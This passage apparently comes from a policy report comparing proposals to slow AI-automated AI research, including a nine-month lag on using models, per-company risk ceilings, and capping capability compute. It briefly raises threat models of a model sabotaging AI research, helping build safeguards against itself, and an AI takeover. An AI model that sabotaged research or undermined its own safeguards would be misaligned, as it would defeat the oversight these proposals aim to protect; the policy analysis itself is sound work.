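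The alternative to minimum shares would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. On the recent *TasteVal* trend, a model nine months behind the frontier has about an eighth of the leading model's multiplier. The rule would have the most effect when progress was fastest. Lifland and colleagues would ideally exempt safety research, testing and monitoring. That exemption would raise s relative to p more directly than any of their other measures, but it would also let the newest and least understood model help build the safeguards against itself. The nine-month delay is partly meant to postpone the point at which a model could sabotage AI research.

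The fourth measure is a ceiling on risk, which independent assessors with access to each company would enforce. In the worked example, the ceiling is roughly 1 percent per company per month. Lifland and colleagues prefer this measure in principle because it lets a company with strong evidence of safety move faster, but they worry that assessors would be open to pressure from companies or governments.

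They also think that fixed compute shares cause most of the delay too early, while models are relatively weak. They would rather have it later, when the danger is greater and AI can do more of the safety work. Gan's baseline instead favors an early start because it makes a different assumption about s.

IFP, a US think tank, proposes a conditional version in which the government would set thresholds for automated AI research and act only once a company exceeded them. Incentives would then move compute and staff towards spreading existing AI more widely, or towards research that makes further automation safer.

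Safety currently gets a small enough share of compute to leave room for such a shift. Gan cites an Anthropic figure that about 6 percent of research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose these shares regularly and independent auditors to verify them. They estimate that capping compute for capability research at 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay an AI-driven surge in progress by about a year. They expect that year to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more lasting policy in place.
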